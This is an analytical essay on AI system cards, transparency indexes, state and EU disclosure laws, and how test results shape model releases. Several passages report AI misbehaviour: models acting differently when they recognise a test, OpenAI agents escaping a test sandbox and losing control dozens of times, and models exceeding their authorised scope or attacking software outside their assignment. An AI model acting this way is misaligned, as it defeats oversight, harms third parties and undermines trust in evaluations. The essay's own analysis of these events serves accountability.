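| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers wrote the other six |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave companies an average of 62% of the points for describing what their models could do, but 24% for risks and 17% for computing power. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported higher scores in all three areas. Much of that improvement came from a new method, in which the researchers asked companies for information. Companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions because of these requests, so the gain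 owed little to system cards.

The average then fell by 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 of the questions and changed another 36, often to make them stricter, so the two averages don't measure the same thing. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). This affects the scores because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

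Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's system card for o3 gave less detail than its GPT-4 card about how the company enforces its rules. The GPT-4 card described how reviewers and automated systems found people who broke the rules, and how OpenAI warned, suspended or banned them. The o3 card contained little more than a statement that the model can refuse to make a picture when a request may violate OpenAI's policies.

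In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the 2025 edition of the index as the latest, so the index had not yet covered any card of more than 200 pages.

### Scores beside page counts

Two pairs of models allow a comparison between a longer and a shorter card in the same edition. The percentages are shares of the available points. The questions changed between editions, so scores are comparable only within each pair.

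| | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude 2, 2023 | Claude 4, 2025 | Gemini 2.5, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages in the card | about 60 | under 20 | 120 | 6 for the first preview |
| Risks | 57% | 29% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Capabilities | 100% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Training data (its sources, in 2025) | 20% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Computing power | 14% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
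| Total score out of 100 | 48 | 36 | 46 | 41 |

In both pairs, the developer with the longer card scored much higher on risks and safeguards, which are the main subjects of a system card. On training data and computing power, the developer with the longer card scored higher in 2023 but lower in 2025. This fits how the cards grew, since Anthropic added pages on alignment, welfare and dangerous capabilities, not on how it built the model.

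Two pairs are a very small sample, and the four models come from only three companies. A company that is more willing to discuss risks may both write a longer card and publish more elsewhere. Google also had an advantage in the 2025 comparison because it submitted its own report to the index, while the researchers assembled Anthropic's from public sources and Anthropic then commented on it.

Total scores are less closely connected with length. In 2024 Anthropic scored 51 and OpenAI 49, although the card for Claude 3, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was about 20 pages shorter than GPT-4's. The card for Claude 4, Anthropic's next scored model, was three times as long as Claude 3's, but the company's total fell to 46.

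One reason is that 34 of the index's questions in 2025 concerned the resources behind a model, compared with ten about its risks and the safeguards built into it. Anthropic could have added another hundred pages of alignment tests to the Claude 4 card without raising its score.

IBM set the record of 95 points by answering the index's questions one by one. Wan and colleagues had given companies sample answers, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples. For outsiders who want the 100 facts the index covers, a list of answers works better than a long card. Such a list would be much less useful to someone trying to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack.

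### Other audits

The *AI Transparency Atlas* gives safety much more weight. In its first part, the researchers sorted the contents of 100 model cards from Hugging Face into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical categories is "often" below 50%, but of the percentages given in the paper's text, only the one for interpretability is that low.

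For the second part, the researchers built software that searched the web for documentation on 50 models and had three language models vote on how complete it was. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the score. Each model could lose up to four points per topic for missing information on deception, hallucinations (answers a model makes up) and child safety, so the 50 models could lose 200 points per topic. They lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

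Anthropic and xAI both reached about 80% on this measure. xAI had scored 14 on the Stanford index, and its card for Grok 4 was short. The Atlas covered newer models and gave little weight to computing power, which may explain much of the gap. Automated scoring may also explain some of it. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies, it found facts that people had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to filter out.

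In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators for any evaluation concerning children, sexual content or child sexual abuse material. They chose the generators from popular rankings and read the documents themselves.

| Generators | What the card reports |
| --- | --- |
| Sora and Sora 2 (OpenAI) | All three subjects |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | Sexual content only |
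| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | None of the three |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No public card |

Kale and colleagues warn that a developer may have safeguards it doesn't document. Testing for child sexual abuse material is also unusually hard, because producing it is illegal in the United States even for a safety test. Developers therefore test harmless substitutes or avoid the subject. But a developer could explain that in a paragraph, so lack of space is a poor excuse for the seven cards that don't cover the subject. The audit also shows that average length can mislead, since five of the 14 products have no card to measure.

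*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public bodies, includes a similar check against the EU's AI Act. Its researchers scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions worth up to two points each. The mean score was 64.1%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38 of 42 points. Google's small Gemma 2 2B tied for third with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B, so more powerful models don't necessarily have more complete documentation.

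The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices more broadly. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Anthropic had published its 317-page card for Fable 5 a month before that edition. A company can describe its risks at length and still get a mediocre grade for how it handles them, so the grades don't show whether long cards disclose more.

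### What stays missing, and the reasons for it

Claude 4 had the longest system card of any model in the comparison above. Anthropic still earned none of the nine points for computing power and none of the five for the size, makeup and accessibility of the training data. It also did not earn the one point for basic properties, which include the model's size and architecture. The later Mythos Preview card was twice as long but still described the training data only in general terms.

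Google gave the most specific reasons for withholding such facts. The table lists its reasons alongside companies that published the same kind of information for the 2025 index.

| Missing information | Google's reason | Companies that published it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Attackers could plant harmful material in the sources | IBM, on every question |
| Model size and architecture | Competitors could reverse-engineer the model | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, among others |
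| Computing power used | Combined with other facts, it could reveal trade secrets | IBM and Writer |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to measure it | IBM and Writer, for energy and water |
| Total cost | The figure is highly confidential | IBM, about $10 million for one model, and Writer, $7 to 8 million |

Anthropic gave one general reason for not disclosing its answers to 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose its answers to 33.

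Wan and colleagues also cite legal exposure as a likely reason companies withhold information. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Publishing evidence of a risk could also make it easier for injured customers to sue, which may be why companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks.

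Trade secrecy is a real concern for developers competing at the frontier, and IBM's example doesn't refute it. The IBM model in the cost row is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its training methods are probably worth less to a rival than those behind Claude or Gemini. Still, IBM's and Writer's answers show that publication is possible, and some of Google's reasons apply only to exact figures. A developer could give a range for computing power, or report its energy use and measurement method.

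The security argument also has limits. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft. They evidently found a level of detail that informed readers without helping thieves, and could look for a similar level when describing their training data.

How much these gaps matter depends on the reader. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her books needs the list of sources, however many safety tests the card reports. A regulator may need computing power figures to compare developers. A biosecurity specialist can do without both if the card explains the weapons tests well. Anyone who relies on benchmark scores needs to know how much the training data overlapped with the tests, but no company in the 2025 index adequately reported this.

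Outsiders who want to check a developer's work by repeating it also need the code used to build the model, and even a long card doesn't replace that code. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, a separate yearly survey of the field, found that developers release most models without it, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

### Why presence on a checklist is not quality

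An index usually records whether information exists, which is easier to judge than how good the information is. The 2025 Stanford index gave IBM and Anthropic one point each for testing risks before release and publishing the results. That point leaves out most of what a specialist would want to know. IBM published seven scores, such as 0.81 for leaking personal information, while Anthropic's results included more than ten evaluations in biology and chemistry alone.

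A long account can still lack the details someone would need to check it. The next table shows how many of the 13 companies in that index met each standard.

| | List what they considered | Report test results | Release code and prompts to repeat the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Nearly every company reported benchmark scores, which help to sell the product, but outsiders could repeat the capability tests of only two, AI21 Labs and IBM. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the three companies that measured how well their safeguards worked, but readers could not check the results.

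Ghosh and colleagues found that developers explain their tests less well than outsiders do. Where a developer and another organization had both reported results, they checked each report for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The outside reports included 16.6% of this information and the developers' reports included none. The researchers also checked how well the benchmarks themselves were documented, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the items on their list. Adding more scores that are this poorly documented makes a card longer without making it much easier to check.

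Developers who follow checklists such as STREAM would report more of these details, but much of the evidence in the longest cards now has a weakness that better reporting can't fix.

### What evaluation awareness does to added tests

When a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, the result is too favorable, and the size of the error depends on how often this happens.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of simulated conversations, but never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 29% of them, its rate in the rest is about 1.4%. If it recognizes 90%, its rate in the rest is 10%. In about 29% of its audit transcripts for Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately suspected a test. The 1.4% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for that model, because a model that suspects a test may not change its behavior.

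A perfect result is also weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs, a standard calculation puts its rate of misbehavior below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognized 900 of those runs as tests, only the other 100 are informative and the limit rises to about 3%, even though the card would still report 1,000 clean runs.

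A developer could run ten times as many tests to make up for the loss, but this works only if the runs in which the model doesn't recognize the test are typical, and they may not be. A model might recognize extreme situations, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer, as artificial more easily than a routine coding task. The tests for the worst behavior would then be the least reliable, and repeating them would make the results more precise without correcting the error.

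The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction might do something it would refuse to do in reality.

Similar simulations can all share the same flaw, so many pages of them add less evidence than a reader might expect from the page count. Different kinds of evidence help more, such as examining a model's internals or monitoring how employees use it. Such monitoring exposed what Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview had missed.

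For each behavioral test, the most useful facts about awareness would be how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. Ghosh and colleagues include awareness among the things evaluators should address before running a test. None of the Stanford index's 100 questions covers awareness, so a developer would get no more points for investigating it thoroughly than for ignoring it.

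## Whether publication duties and release decisions give the card force

California now requires a short public report for every new frontier model, and the European Union requires a longer one that goes mainly to regulators. These laws make it harder for a company to skip a card, but they require much less public disclosure than the leading developers already provide. Whether cards affect releases is a separate question. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies made these decisions before outsiders could read any card.

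### From promises to laws

In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Neither promise carried a penalty, and the companies that published cards late or not at all in 2025 faced little more than criticism.

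The table shows how the duties stood in December 2026.

| Source | What the developer publishes | What goes only to officials | Timing | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Safety tests, limits and suitable uses of significant new models | Some information about risks | With new releases, no fixed deadline | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework and how the company applies it | Details too sensitive to publish | Framework by February 2025 | None |
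| Developers' own frameworks | Test findings or risk reports, as each company promises | Varies | Set by the company | None by themselves |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework, and a transparency report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Report by deployment, internal summaries normally every three months, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
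| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A framework and other risk documents | Company filings and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data, and in some cases summaries of the framework and model report | Technical documentation on request, the full model report, serious incidents | Model report by the time of release, incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

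SB 53 required developers to publish frameworks, which the major ones were already doing voluntarily. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged this practice but found that not all of the major developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who releases such a model must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or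 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card that includes all this counts as the report.

Two of the excuses from 2025 would be harder to use now. A company can't exempt a model by saying it isn't at the frontier, because the law defines a frontier model by computing power. Calling a model "Experimental" doesn't exempt it either if outsiders can use it. But the law doesn't count a model as deployed when outsiders are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company could try to describe a public preview that way. Each large developer also decides, in its own framework, how much it can change a model before it owes a new report.

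Another gap is that SB 53 penalizes only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish the basic facts but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

New York largely copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, uses California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's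 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. This power may matter more than the fines. If it extends to the contents of the public documents, the office could require developers to report the same tests in the same way, which California's law doesn't do.

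In the EU, duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full model report that explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and includes samples of the model's answers from the relevant tests. The regulator may therefore get the kind of detail Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports. The public gets a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

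The only EU duty that directly addresses a gap in long system cards is the required summary of training data. Developers must publish it whatever the model's risk, but it can be a separate document, and they have until August 2027 to publish it for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### Length and caution

None of these laws explains why cards grew so long. Anthropic's first card of more than 100 pages came out in May 2025, before California passed SB 53, and the law requires only summaries. About 90 of the 317 pages in the Fable 5 card cover capability benchmarks and model welfare, which SB 53 doesn't mention. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released a month after the law took effect, was about 30 pages long.

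The law gives companies more reason to be careful than to write at length. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not misstate how well it follows its framework. Each extra page on those subjects adds another chance of error. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest developer shouldn't have to cut its card for fear of being wrong. But a company's lawyers may still prefer a short, heavily qualified passage.

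Developers may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers could not count on this before, because developers could leave information out of a voluntary card without explanation.

The legal duty to follow one's own framework may have a larger effect on what companies promise. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. Its system cards now refer to both. The separation makes legal sense, because a company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing them. But readers have another set of terms to learn and have to check which document a finding belongs to.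 A promise in the RSP may sound as firm as one in the compliance framework but be much harder for the state to enforce.

European rules may have influenced which subjects some recent documents cover. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic listed the same four when it described outside testing in the Mythos Preview card, and Google covers all four in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Google's title also resembles "Safety and Security Model Report", the Code's name for the document that goes to the AI Office. Both companies had worked on most of these risks before the Code existed, so the similarities don't prove that the Code had any effect. They do suggest how a legal duty could lead to longer public documents, since a company that has written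 a detailed report for a regulator can publish most of it with little extra work.

### The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

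The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people or hiding what it can do, for a model rated High for cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex had that rating, but the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. It argued that this omission would be illegal because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework.

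OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

OpenAI's position is weak both on what the framework required and on whether the system card was an adequate place to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A sentence in a card published with the model is a poor substitute for that process,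 because it lets the company interpret a rule while applying it.

The second question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and has said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without the underlying results, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long enough to be dangerous.

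OpenAI's good faith might not settle the matter either, because the good-faith exemption in SB 53 covers misleading statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. A court would still have to decide what an unclear framework required, and a company could benefit from having written it unclearly.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it seems to have announced no action on the claim since. The dispute still shows one way cards now matter, because OpenAI had to publicly defend a particular passage against people who had compared it with the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies choose their own plan and need only follow it and describe it honestly.

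### What happens before release

SB 53 requires the public report when a developer deploys a model, so accidents during testing can stay out of public documents. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents that contains only anonymized, aggregated information.

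Even the state may not hear about a serious accident. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell California, because the state's law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

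The law's text makes KQED's conclusion slightly less certain. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would still have to show that the model deceived OpenAI and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so KQED may well be right.

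In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the change might help prevent a disaster but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both could be true, and the proposal would close a gap in the law whatever OpenAI's motive.

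California then sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack under older, more general laws. It sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has investigated openly and worked with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

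If the argument about misleading assurances succeeds, it could make system cards riskier to write than SB 53 does. Cards contain many public statements about safeguards, and unfair competition law isn't limited to catastrophic risk. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, one defendant would need 400 violations to reach the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct and change how it operates.

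The complaint also includes OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 cyberattacks. The public learned the number because the state investigated and sued, and the state says OpenAI still hasn't provided details of every incident because it refused to do so.

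### Whether test results change what companies release

A card usually comes out on release day, after the company has made its release decision, but the tests it describes may still have influenced that decision. In most of the cases below, the test results changed who could use a model or which safeguards it had, and the card explained this afterwards.

| Case | What prompted the decision | What the company did | Role of the card |
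| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Advice from outside red teamers | Limited the first release to trusted users | Reported the advice and the limits |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed stronger safeguards | Released it with ASL-3 protections | Recorded a precaution already taken |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A High rating, and OpenAI's judgement on autonomy | Released it without the disputed safeguards | Justified the decision |
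| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Its skill at hacking | Gave it only to selected partners | Recorded the decision and much of the evidence |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Users' anger at a hidden safeguard | Made the safeguard visible within 48 hours | Caused the change by disclosing the safeguard |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its permitted scope | Shelved the planned October release | None, since the decision came before any launch |

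Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, its strongest model, which is good evidence that test results can change a release. Epoch AI's later index suggests that Anthropic's concern about the model had a real basis, though critics had suspected a publicity campaign.

The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence that safety frameworks control releases. Anthropic had found catastrophic risks to be low, and it wrote in the card that the RSP did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic withheld it at its own discretion, so no one could have predicted the decision from the RSP alone. The company could have chosen differently if a competitor had been about to release a similar model.

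SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish some report on Mythos Preview. The law's definition of deployment includes giving a model to a third party for use, and the partners were using Mythos Preview to defend software, not just evaluating it. A few pages would have been enough to comply, so Anthropic chose to write the other 240 or so.

The restriction was also more of a delay than a refusal. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). A week later, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it put Fable 5, a newer model with extra cyber safeguards, on general sale. The delay gave partners time to fix some flaws and Anthropic time to develop those safeguards. According to the same briefing, the federal government suspended Mythos 5, the version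 without the extra safeguards, within a week of its launch. So the government could also change who had access, regardless of the release plans in Anthropic's card.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of tests stopping a release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public launch planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized. A coding agent with this fault, if asked to repair one program, might also change another without permission.

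The tests were probably not the only reason. OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and California had opened a formal investigation that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Another accident would have been unusually damaging. Without these pressures, OpenAI might have accepted the same test results.

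OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model sometimes attacked software outside its assignment in the UK institute's simulations. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 may have been very different from those simulations, so GPT-6.1 could have been much worse. Without the internal results, outsiders can't tell how much worse, or what result would have been good enough. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report about its predecessor. Only a comparison of the two models on the same tests would show whether the company had fixed the problem or decided to tolerate it.

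Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it never deploys. Developers therefore have the least obligation to publish the results that were bad enough to stop a release, and system cards consist almost entirely of results that developers found acceptable. Anthropic's account of its internal Model 2, in the August risk report, is a rare exception. Readers would learn more about where a company sets its threshold for release from a short public note on each shelved model, giving the test it failed and the result the developer had wanted, than from another long card for a model that passed.
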